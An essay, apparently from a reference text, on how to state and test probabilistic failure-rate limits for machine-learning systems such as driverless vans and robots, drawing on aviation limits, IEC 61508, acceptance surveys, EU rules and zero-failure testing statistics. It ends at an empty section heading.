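# Provable probabilistic safety boundaries for deployed AI systems

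## What does it mean for a deployed system to meet a probabilistic safety boundary?

A probabilistic safety boundary is a numerical limit on how often a deployed system may fail under given conditions. A system provably meets the boundary when its developer or an independent assessor can show, under declared assumptions and confidence level, that its true failure rate is below the limit. Aviation and robotics already have such limits, but it is harder to show that systems built on machine learning, such as automated vehicles and household robots, meet one. These systems work in surroundings too varied to list in advance, and their behaviour is learned from data, so nobody can check it line by line as one might check a short program.

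Suppose the maker of a driverless delivery van claims, with 95% confidence, that the van's emergency braking fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. To make this claim precise, the maker has to define what counts as a failure, what counts as a demand, and what 95% confidence means.

A *failure* is an outcome that counts as unsafe under a rule written before testing. For the van, the rule might treat any contact with a person, an animal or another vehicle as unsafe. A stop five centimetres short of a cyclist would then be a success. If the rule instead required half a metre of clearance, the same stop would be a failure and the same van would have a higher failure rate. The rule has to be written before testing because an engineer who has already seen the results can, without intending to be dishonest, write it so that bad outcomes don't count as failures.

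A *demand* is an occasion on which the system must act correctly, such as when the van must brake to avoid a collision. Braking hard for a shadow on an empty road does not count, because there was no collision to avoid. The failure rate per mile depends on how often demands occur. A van that fails once in 10,000 demands fails once in 500,000 miles if it meets a demand every 50 miles, but once in 100,000 miles in denser traffic, where it meets one every 10 miles. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites limits of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. We can't rank these two limits without first converting them to a common unit.

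The van has a failure rate only relative to an *operational distribution*, the probabilities with which situations arise in actual use. Suppose it fails on one in 1,000 demands at night and one in 100,000 by day. If 5% of demands come at night, the overall rate is about 6 in 100,000, which is within the limit. If a new contract brings evening deliveries and the night share rises to 20%, the rate becomes about 21 in 100,000, twice the limit, although the van has not changed. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the same sum in general form for a neural network. They multiply the probability of each possible input in use by 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, then add up the results. The total is the probability of failure on demand, a term engineers know from the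 safety standard IEC 61508.

The *threshold*, θ, is the largest failure rate that someone has agreed to accept, here 0.0001. Who should make that decision is a question of both policy and engineering.

### Residual risk

He and colleagues work on embodied AI, meaning AI models joined to a physical machine, and they put the definition in a form that covers more than single demands. Let *x* be a scenario, a sequence of events such as one trip across town. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the scenario is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Then

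residual risk = E[*f*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from P(*x*; φ, π),

where φ stands for the dynamics of the system and π for the dynamics of its surroundings. Because *f* takes only the values 0 and 1, the expectation is the probability that a scenario ends in failure. An assessor who cares about severity can let *f* take larger values for worse outcomes, and the expectation becomes expected harm. The system meets the boundary if E[*f*(*x*)] < θ.

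The distribution of scenarios depends on φ as well as on π. A van that follows too closely will meet more emergencies than one that keeps a safe distance on the same streets. A software update can therefore change the failure rate in two ways, by changing how the van handles emergencies and by changing how many it gets into.

He and colleagues also divide the variables in the system's surroundings into two groups. Some, like the weather, follow distributions that hardly depend on the system, and an assessor can estimate them from records. Others change in response to the system. For example, people may learn that the van always yields and step out in front of it on purpose. For this second group, the article proposes modeling a reasonable worst case, using law, regulation and knowledge of the field to limit what adversaries are assumed to do. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the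 residual risk depend on how much malice the assessor thought it reasonable to allow, so the figure can no longer be read as a forecast of how often failures will happen.

### The chance of failure and the chance of a wrong bound

The van maker's claim contains two probabilities that readers often confuse. The one in 10,000 figure limits the chance that the van's braking fails on a randomly chosen demand. The 95% confidence level applies to the assessor's procedure, which, if repeated on fresh sets of tests, must produce a bound below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. The two can vary independently. An assessor might support a limit of one in 100 at 99.9% confidence, or one in a million at 60%.

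He and colleagues show how they nest when they describe probably approximately correct learning, a theory of what a finite sample can establish about a whole distribution. Its guarantees have the form

P( E[*x* violates *H*] < ε ) > 1 − α.

*H* is a hypothesis such as "the van stops in time". The inner expectation is the failure rate across scenarios, and ε is its upper limit. The outer probability is over all the samples the assessor might have drawn, and α is the share of those samples that would mislead the assessor.

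Suppose the van fails exactly once in 10,000 demands, which just misses the boundary, and the assessor accepts the claim after 30,000 independent demands without a failure. The van's chance of passing this test is 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or just under 5%, and a worse van would pass less often. The outer probability of 95% means only that a van that misses the boundary would fail this test at least 95% of the time.

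The probability that a van is safe after passing a test at 95% confidence depends on which designs are tested, and can be well below 95%. Imagine 1,000 designs, of which 900 fail once in 10,000 demands and 100 fail once in ten million. About 45 of the bad designs pass by luck, along with practically all of the good ones, so roughly 31% of the designs that pass do not meet the boundary. With 100 bad designs and 900 good ones, the same test at the same confidence level reduces that share to about half of one percent. To estimate the probability that a particular van is safe, the assessor also needs a prior, a probability held before the tests began, which a confidence bound does not contain.

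Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use the term "fundamental confidence fallacy" for the belief that an interval already computed from a sample has the stated probability of containing the true value. They quote Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals in the 1930s. Asked whether this belief was correct, he replied that the answer was "obviously in the negative". In his view, the user of an interval decides to act as if the value lies inside it, following a policy that will be right a known share of the time. Morey and colleagues use a deliberately silly procedure to show how little that can imply about any one interval. A similar procedure for safety bounds would roll a 20-sided die, report a failure rate of zero on a 20, and report a rate of at most 100% on any other roll. For any system that ever fails, this procedure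 is right 95% of the time, even though none of its reports gives any information about the system's failure rate.

*Frequentist Inference without Repeated Sampling* (2019) defends a less strict reading. It treats the observed interval as a random pick from all the intervals the procedure could have produced, which makes 95% a kind of probability. It notes that the statisticians Cox and Hinkley also found such talk reasonable, given appropriate cautions. For safety claims, the 1,000 designs are a good reason for caution, because an assessor usually knows something about the designs that come forward, and with that knowledge the bound is no longer just a random pick.

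The mistake is common among experts. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. About 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference. Anyone who publishes a safety bound should expect most readers to take "95% confidence" as "95% likely to be safe".

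Controlling long-run error is still useful, especially for a regulator who rules on many systems. If every assessor follows a valid procedure and its assumptions hold, at most 5% of the bounds they compute will be too low. That 5% is a share of all the bounds, including those for systems that failed the test.

### Three ways to argue that a system is safe enough

He and colleagues compare three approaches. The most familiar is empirical evaluation, in which engineers run the system many times in a simulator, average *f* over the runs, and compute a confidence interval for that average. But the runs come from P(*x*; φ̂, π̂), where the hats mark the simulator's approximations of the system and the world, so the interval applies to the failure rate of a simulated van on simulated streets. The real rate may be higher. Testing on real streets removes the discrepancy, but it is slow and expensive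 and puts people at risk.

The most ambitious approach is what the article calls provable deterministic safety, a proof that *f*(*x*) = 0 for every scenario the system could meet. This has worked for systems in simple environments. For a car or a household robot, the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the surroundings, and some of the methods take exponential time. The methods are also conservative, because to cover every unusual case they classify some safe behaviour as dangerous. To the knowledge of He and colleagues, nobody has proved that an automated vehicle will never crash in real traffic. *Rethinking Robot Safety* (2026), a thesis from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, reaches a similar conclusion about robot control. Provable guarantees have worked in structured settings, but they are hard to obtain when a robot has many moving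 parts or when its task and surroundings keep changing.

He and colleagues argue for a third approach, provable probabilistic safety, in which engineers prove only that E[*f*(*x*)] < θ. The system may fail in some corner cases, as long as those cases are rare enough in total. Because the target is an average, assessors can use sampling as part of the proof and don't have to examine every corner case. Engineers prove whatever bound they can, then improve the system and prove a lower one. He and colleagues rate this approach as reliable as deterministic proof and almost as feasible as simulation.

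The case against requiring deterministic proof in general is strong, but the article rates the third approach too generously. Both empirical evaluation and the third approach draw samples and average the results. The third also requires a bound on the difference between simulator and world, for which He and colleagues define an error term for each source of discrepancy. Until those terms can be estimated reliably, the third approach is simulation used to support a stronger conclusion. The article concedes that for methods based directly on sampling, reliable performance in the real world "still cannot be assured" without a general framework for such errors.

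He et al. also use θ loosely, treating it both as the level of risk that society accepts and as a figure that engineers select because it is feasible to prove, and then lower. These are different quantities. The system has to meet the threshold, and the upper confidence bound is the level of risk that the evidence supports. If a developer may choose the threshold after seeing that bound, any system can meet its boundary.

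He and colleagues claim to be the first to stress that this third approach needs rigorous investigation, and say that earlier work on AI safety mostly mentioned the idea in passing. Of the four predecessors they name, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote about proving bounds on the probability of undesirable outcomes, Seshia and colleagues about verifying quantitative requirements, and Bensalem and colleagues about provable statistical guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss upper bounds on the probability of harm at length, but He and colleagues find that their approach relies on explicit models of the world, which bring back the conservatism of formal proof. This is a roughly fair description of recent AI papers. Bensalem and colleagues do sketch a method, in which a monitor accepts only inputs that resemble ones the neural network handled well before, but they leave the last step of the derivation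 to future work. The quantity itself is older than any of these papers, as the entry in IEC 61508 shows.

The supplement to the article also distinguishes the approach from quantitative risk assessment, in which experts trace how an accident might unfold and assign a probability to each path. The objection is that different experts, using different methods, reach different answers. He and colleagues hope that a model of the environment that learns from data will be more objective. Such a model removes some of the judgement, but somebody still has to choose which data to collect and what counts as a failure.

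### Deterministic, probabilistic and statistical guarantees

Bensalem and colleagues sort guarantees by strength, which helps classify the van maker's claim. A deterministic guarantee means that there are no failures, and a probabilistic guarantee means that there are none with a certain probability. A statistical guarantee has the form P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, where err is the error rate in operation and δ is the risk that the sample misled the assessor (called α above). A statistical guarantee is the weakest of the three because it adds doubt about the measurement to the chance of failure.

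"Fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands" is a probabilistic guarantee if the bound is certain to hold. Adding "at 95% confidence" makes it a statistical one. He and colleagues state their goal as E[*f*(*x*)] < θ, with no confidence level, but the sampling methods they recommend can establish this only at some level of confidence, so the resulting guarantee is weaker than the stated goal. Bensalem and colleagues openly settle for a statistical guarantee. They hold that uncertainty about the environment makes deterministic guarantees unachievable in practice, and that there are no practical methods for tight probabilistic ones.

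Their paper also uses the phrase "safety boundary" in a different sense. Engineers who take what it calls the binary view try to determine exactly what a system can and cannot do, and the boundary separates the two, so that they can operate the system with confidence inside it. Bensalem and colleagues think this suits simple, predictable systems and prefer to measure the safety of complex AI systems in probabilities. A *probabilistic* safety boundary is a limit on a rate, and a system that meets it can still fail in any situation.

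### What "provable" can mean

Mathematics alone cannot establish a failure rate on public roads, because that rate is an empirical fact. Writers use "provable" for guarantees of very different strengths. The physicist Max Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, asks for harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, so that not even a superintelligent adversary could cause it.

The online essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* argues for a more limited guarantee. It starts from the premise that every proof about a physical system rests on a model. Nobody is going to formally verify that Newtonian physics is correct, but one can verify that, if it is, the car will not crash in a given situation. The essay then discusses Responsibility Sensitive Safety, a formal set of driving rules. In the essay's original wording, if other cars obeyed the law, a car that followed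 these rules would have accidents only when its sensors were wrong. A reader objected that the road might be more slippery than the car estimates, that the software might misread the street layout, and that pedestrians do not follow the rules. The revised sentence makes exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning, and it refers to accidents the car *causes* rather than accidents it *has*. The revision did not change the proof, but it stated premises the proof had relied on from the start.

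The bracketed words in the title come from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who commented on the essay that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". He distinguished chance variation among familiar kinds of situation, which he regards as a solved problem, from ignorance of what kinds of situation there are. He argued that a proof of safety would need a perfect measure of that ignorance, which he thinks is impossible. He proposed that the field speak of "provable safety modulo assumptions", state the assumptions explicitly, and measure progress by how far researchers shrink them. The author agreed and renamed the essay.

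For the van, the provable part is a conditional statement. If the test demands came from the same distribution as real deliveries and were independent of one another, the testers recorded every failure, and the van on the road is the van they tested, then the procedure gives too low a bound at most 5% of the time. This follows from ordinary probability theory, and nobody disputes it. The conditions are empirical, and the 95% confidence level does not cover the chance that one of them is false. If an assessor sees a one-in-ten chance that the test routes were unlike the delivery routes, that is a bigger worry than the 5%, and more testing on the same routes will not reduce it.

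So the van maker's sentence left out most of what a reader would need in order to check it. A complete claim states:

- the system version, down to the software release, because a bound for one release does not carry over to the next without fresh verification
- the failure rule, fixed before testing
- the unit, whether demand, trip, hour or mile
- the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system may operate, and the distribution of situations within it
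- the threshold θ, chosen before anyone has seen the results
- the confidence level and the procedure behind it
- the assumptions, each in a form that somebody else could test.

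## How low must the failure rate be, and who decides?

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the best-known numerical safety limit, was based on what the industry had already achieved. According to the training firm Sassofia's (2024) summary of European guidance, past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and about 10% of those came from failures in the aeroplane's systems. It seemed reasonable that new designs should do no worse, which gives a limit for all the systems together of one serious accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. This limit is then divided equally among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident in a large aircraft, giving 10⁻⁹ for each (Vertical, *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*).

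The 10⁻⁹ figure is therefore the allowance for one failure condition, such as a total loss of flight control. The allowance for all systems together is 10⁻⁷, a hundred times larger. He et al. overlook this distinction when they present 10⁻⁹ as the threshold for deploying aircraft. They also cite the European specification for small aeroplanes, although the division by 100 assumes a large one.

A failure that meets the limit is called "extremely improbable", which Sassofia (2024) explains as so unlikely that nobody expects it during the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. Whether a failure at the limit is that unlikely depends on how many hours the type flies. Over ten million hours, a failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 1% chance of ever occurring, and 100 such conditions would produce about one accident. Over 100 million hours, the same 100 conditions would produce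 about ten.

### Converting a limit from one unit to another

IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers analyze the hazard to choose a level before they design the system. Each level has two failure-rate ranges, one for functions that are rarely needed and one for functions in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent use) |
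|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The first range applies only to functions needed at most once a year. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, which is why the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000.

The driverless delivery van shows why that rule matters. It averages 25 miles per hour and has to brake in an emergency every 50 miles, or once every two hours, so its limit of one failure per 10,000 demands equals 5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. Under the hourly measure that the standard requires, this rate is five times too high for even SIL 1, the lowest level. If makers could choose the per-demand measure instead, they could claim SIL 4, the strictest level, for the same brake.

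The same limit allows many more failures across a whole fleet. A van that works 2,000 hours a year meets 1,000 demands and, if it is exactly at the limit, fails once in ten years. A fleet of 1,000 such vans has 100 failures a year. In denser traffic, with a demand every 10 miles, it has 500. To keep the fleet to one failure a year on the quieter roads, the limit would have to be one in a million demands.

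He and colleagues quote a limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per item for manipulation robots, taken from a 2025 article by Howe and Liu on how reliable robotic manipulation is in the real world. At one failure per 10,000 objects, a robot that moves 1,000 objects an hour could fail every ten hours on average and still meet the limit. That might be tolerable in a warehouse if a failure means a dropped parcel, but hardly if it means a crushed hand.

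### What people say they would accept

He and colleagues also write that automated vehicles would be ready for large-scale deployment with a crash rate below 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", a risk that half of respondents accept. The figure comes from a survey of 499 people by Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* A later paper, Liu, Wang and Vincent's *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, makes clear that the figure is the risk of death per person per year, not a crash rate.

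The survey used what its authors call an expressed-preference approach. Respondents read statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes", with frequencies of death from one in 1,000 to one in ten million. One group judged human-driven vehicles and another judged self-driving ones. The researchers counted the answers "easy to accept" and "fully accept" as acceptance, fitted a curve of acceptance against the logarithm of the risk, and read off the risk that half the respondents would accept. They later repeated the survey in South Korea. In deaths per million people per year, the results were:

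| | Actual traffic deaths | Accepted by half, human drivers | Accepted by half, self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 188 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| South Korea | 85 | 10 | 2.2 |

Half the Chinese respondents would not readily accept even human driving unless it became about 90 times safer, yet people in China use the roads every day. Liu and colleagues explain that people tolerate higher risks than they call acceptable because they need the benefits of vehicles. The answer "hard to accept" counted as a rejection, though it might describe that kind of tolerance. The absolute figure is therefore a poor measure of the risk the public would tolerate.

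The ratio between the two kinds of vehicle is more stable, with respondents in both countries wanting self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* applies this ratio to the actual global death rate and gets three to five deaths per 100,000, or 30 to 50 per million. That is 60 to 100 times higher than the figure He and colleagues quote, although both come from the same survey. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that a fourfold to fivefold improvement is "tolerable" and a hundredfold improvement is "broadly acceptable".

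The Chinese respondents were a convenience sample from one city, Tianjin, and in the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?* the researchers called their results "not conclusive". The Korean survey supports the ratio, but the risk that half of the Korean respondents accepted from self-driving vehicles was more than four times the Chinese figure.

Deaths per person per year is also a poor unit for approving a vehicle, because it depends on how many are on the road. If self-driving cars made up a thousandth of Chinese traffic and were twice as deadly per mile as human drivers, they would cause about 0.4 deaths per million people per year, which is within the limit. The same cars would far exceed the limit if they replaced all the others.

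Comparing self-driving vehicles with human drivers per mile avoids this problem but doesn't settle how much better the vehicles must be. Kalra and Groves argue that regulators should allow vehicles that are only slightly safer than the average driver, because more people would die while waiting for better ones. Liu and colleagues reply that the remaining crashes could provoke a backlash that delays adoption. In their experiment with 292 Chinese students, participants found the same level of risk less acceptable from a self-driving taxi than from a human driver, and lower trust explained the difference. If trust is the reason, the acceptable limit may change as people get used to the technology, even if the vehicles get no safer.

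### Separating the choice of limit from the test

Accident records and surveys can inform a limit, but somebody still has to choose it. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certification procedure in which a public authority, not the developer, makes this choice. In the first stage, the authority sets the acceptable failure probability, θ (δ in the paper), and the input domain, ε, which is the range of disturbances, such as sensor noise, that the system has to handle. In the second stage, the developer runs RoMA, a statistical test of how often small random disturbances change a neural network's answer, and computes an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than θ. A material update to the system, or a change in its domain, requires a new certificate.

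Levy and Perl compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some deaths at legal speeds in return for mobility. Engineering cannot settle that trade-off. The authority publishes δ before the test, so a developer cannot choose a threshold to fit the result.

Their worked example is an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. They treat the limit as a budget to divide among the conditions that could make the camera miss a pedestrian. Each condition *i* has an exposure weight ω*ᵢ*, the estimated frequency of that condition in use, and its own allowance δ*ᵢ*. The weighted allowances must satisfy

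ω₁δ₁ + ω₂δ₂ + … + ω*ₖ*δ*ₖ* ≤ δ.

The paper names three conditions but gives weights in numbers only for sensor noise, which is always present. With invented numbers for the rest, a budget might look like this:

| Condition | Share of operating hours (ω) | Allowed failures per hour in that condition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Glare | 0.05 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
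| Scratched lens | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total | | | 10⁻⁹ |

The camera is allowed to fail 500 times as often with a scratched lens as under ordinary noise, because scratches are rare. If poor maintenance raises the share of hours with a scratched lens to 1%, scratches alone add 2 × 10⁻⁹ to the failure rate, twice the whole budget. The certificate therefore depends on maintenance as well as the neural network.

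A budget of this kind helps make hidden assumptions visible, but the example has serious gaps. The sum covers only the listed conditions and leaves out combinations of them, such as glare scattered by a scratched lens. The units also don't match, because RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image and Levy and Perl compare it directly with a limit per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. If it failed independently on one image in a billion, it would make about one error per 10,000 hours, although a single missed image need not mean a missed stop.

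Nobody could run the test at this limit either. Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples are needed. For 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ images even if none produces an error, which would take about 70,000 years at a million images a second. The case study illustrates the procedure and reports no measurements from a braking system. The limit comes from aviation's allowance for a single failure condition, and the example divides it further among the causes of one braking failure.

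### What laws and company policies require

The EU AI Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, but it does require providers of high-risk systems to choose thresholds in advance. Under Article 9, they must test each system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Levy and Perl are therefore right that the Act gives no number, but they overstate the gap when they claim that no major AI framework says in measurable terms what risk is acceptable.

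Those duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as the National Law Review reported that month. Even then, they will not directly govern emergency braking in cars, because the Act leaves cars to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval.

The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for existing vehicles. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. For the fleet of 1,000 vans, which operates for two million hours a year, the criterion would allow one death every five years. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead uses the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers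 as its benchmark and gives no figure.

The EU and California laws on the most capable AI models set numerical thresholds, but neither sets a maximum probability of failure. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, which must exceed 50 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

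OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit both laws. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. The main thresholds in that older framework, "High" and "Critical", describe what a model can do, for example in cyberattacks, not how often its safeguards fail. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that developers' policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards are inadequate. Such conditions can change. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, as Semafor reported. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a commitment to reduce risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels", a phrase that a numerical limit would have to replace.

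Developers have also begun to discuss safety cases, as OpenAI did in "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" (September 2026). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can include a numerical limit but does not need one, so adopting safety cases does not by itself settle how much risk is acceptable or to whom.

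### The case for and against a number

A published number makes a safety claim refutable, because another tester can repeat the test against the same δ and ε and may find that the certificate doesn't hold. Levy and Perl contrast this with oversight logs and appointed officers, which show that a company followed a process but not how the system behaves. A common limit would also let a regulator compare two products, and it would place responsibility on the developer. Much of that responsibility now falls on human overseers, who tend to trust automated systems too much.

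One objection is that a numerical limit on failures may be more precise than anyone's knowledge. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the probability requirement because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its probability. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. AI systems that take over emergency response or medical triage may be in a similar position. Levy and Perl concede that such uses have no accident record from which to derive a limit and no public consensus on one.

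The other objection is that whoever picks the unit can affect the result. The website MathPages compares two aircraft systems on ten-hour flights. One has a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour throughout. The other has a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the first half hour and zero afterwards. Both have the same chance of failing on each flight and average 10⁻⁹ per hour. On two-hour flights, the first still averages 10⁻⁹, but the second averages 5 × 10⁻⁹ and exceeds the limit, although its risk per flight has not changed.

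The second objection is easier to meet. An authority can specify the unit as well as the limit and require the developer to state the expected number of failures a year for the whole fleet, so that the total is clear even when the failure rate is low. As for the first objection, where nobody can estimate the probability, an authority would be more honest to set a design requirement, as the FAA does, than a numerical limit that no test could check.

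## How low a failure rate can a finite number of tests establish?

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of demands, independently each time. It succeeds once with probability 1 − *p*, twice in a row with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assessor who has seen *n* tests without a failure can ask how high *p* could be before such a run would be too lucky to believe. At 95% confidence, "too lucky" means a chance below 5%, so the upper confidence bound is the *p* that solves

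(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This approximation is slightly conservative. After 10 tests without a failure, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. By 100 tests, the relative difference is less than 2%.

The same equation gives the number of tests needed for a chosen limit. For 1 in 1,000, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, so the assessor needs 2,995 clean tests. The delivery van's limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 clean tests.

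Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra tests than lowering the failure-rate limit does. The 3.00 for 95% confidence becomes 4.61 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%. Cutting the risk of a misleading result from 5% to 0.1% therefore takes 2.3 times as many tests, while a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many.

Allowing no failures often means rejecting systems that meet the limit. A van that fails on average once in 2,000 demands has half the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. Even a van with a tenth of the allowed failure rate would be rejected about a quarter of the time.

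He and colleagues describe a method that gives the same bound as the zero-failure equation when no test fails. It is based on value-at-risk, a measure banks use for losses that they should exceed only rarely. Each test gets a score *Y*, which is positive if the system failed. For the van, *Y* could be the impact speed after a collision, or minus the remaining gap after a safe stop. The value-at-risk, VaR*ε*, is the lowest score that no more than a share ε of demands exceed. The method takes the highest of *N* independent scores. This score is below VaR*ε* only if all *N* scores are, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. If the highest score is not positive, no test failed, and ε bounds the failure rate with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this confidence to 95% gives (1 − ε)ᴺ = 0.05, which is the zero-failure equation in different notation.

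He and colleagues describe selecting ε so that the highest score is at most zero, but the highest score does not depend on ε and is positive if even one test fails. Unlike a simple count, though, the scores can also bound how often the system comes close to failing. If the closest of 2,995 stops left a gap of 40 centimetres, the same argument shows, at 95% confidence, that at most 1 stop in 1,000 leaves a smaller gap.

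### Allowing for failures, miles and hours

When some tests fail, the assessor looks for the failure rate at which so few failures would have only a 5% chance. If *k* of *n* tests failed, the bound is the *p* at which the binomial probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *k* failures add up to 0.05:

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* tests fail. This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. With *k* = 0 only the term (1 − *p*)ⁿ remains, so the zero-failure bound is a special case. The procedure gives too low a bound at most 5% of the time for every possible *p*, without any approximation. Many statistics programs report a two-sided 95% interval by default, which leaves 2.5% on each side, and its upper end after *n* clean tests is about 3.7/*n*.

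Miles and hours don't come in separate trials, but an assessor can cut them into very short slices, each with a tiny chance of failure. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in an exposure *T* is e^(−λ*T*), and the zero-failure bound is 3.00/*T*. With *k* failures, the assessor writes μ for λ*T* and solves

e^(−μ) (1 + μ + μ²/2 + … + μᵏ/*k*!) = 0.05.

The bound is then μ/*T*. The table gives μ for the first few failure counts and the amount of testing needed to establish two of the limits discussed so far.

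| Failures seen | μ at 95% confidence | Tests for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Hours for a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2,995 | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4,742 | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6,294 | 63 million |

Such testing is feasible for the van's brakes. On the quieter roads, 30,000 demands occur over 1.5 million miles, which the fleet of 1,000 vans covers in about 11 days. Establishing a limit of one failure in a million demands would take the whole fleet three years of driving without a failure. Showing that the fleet meets the EU's indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take it 15 years without a death.

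### Why general-purpose formulas fail for rare events

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of an average of independent results that lie between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate exceeds the observed one by no more than

√(ln 20 / 2*n*).

For a million tests this margin is 0.0012. If none of them failed, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of about 1 in 800, while the zero-failure bound gives 3 in a million, about 400 times lower. Hoeffding's inequality is so loose because it must also hold for a system that fails half the time, whose results vary far more than those of a system that almost never fails. Its margin also shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*, so establishing a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 150 million tests without a failure, 5,000 times as many as the zero-failure bound requires. The inequality is still useful when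 the results are graded harms between 0 and 1, since the Clopper-Pearson bound applies only to yes-or-no outcomes.

The choice of formula can greatly change how much testing is needed. Levy and Perl's braking example would need about 70,000 years of testing with Hoeffding's inequality. With the zero-failure bound, it would need 4.6 billion images, or about 77 minutes, for the same limit, confidence level and testing speed. If the limit is actually meant per hour rather than per image, and every wrong answer in an hour's 108,000 images counts as a failure, the zero-failure bound would require about 16 years, so Hoeffding's inequality still accounts for most of the 70,000 years.

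The normal approximation tends to set the upper bound on the failure rate too low. Its bound is the observed rate *p̂* plus 1.645 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). With no failures, both *p̂* and the standard error are zero, so the bound is zero even after a single test. With one failure in 1,000 tests, the formula gives a bound of 2.6 in 1,000, while the Clopper-Pearson bound is 4.7 in 1,000. If the true rate is 3 in 1,000, the normal bound is too low whenever 1,000 tests produce zero failures or one, which happens about 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

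He and colleagues suggest using a bound of this kind, based on the central limit theorem, as the straightforward way to measure sampling error. They warn that it would take impractically many samples for very safe systems. With fewer samples, it can also give wrong bounds. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only where they expect more than 30 failures. At 30 failures, it gives 39.0/*T*, while the exact Poisson bound is 40.7/*T*, a difference that hardly matters.

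### Limits that testing cannot reach

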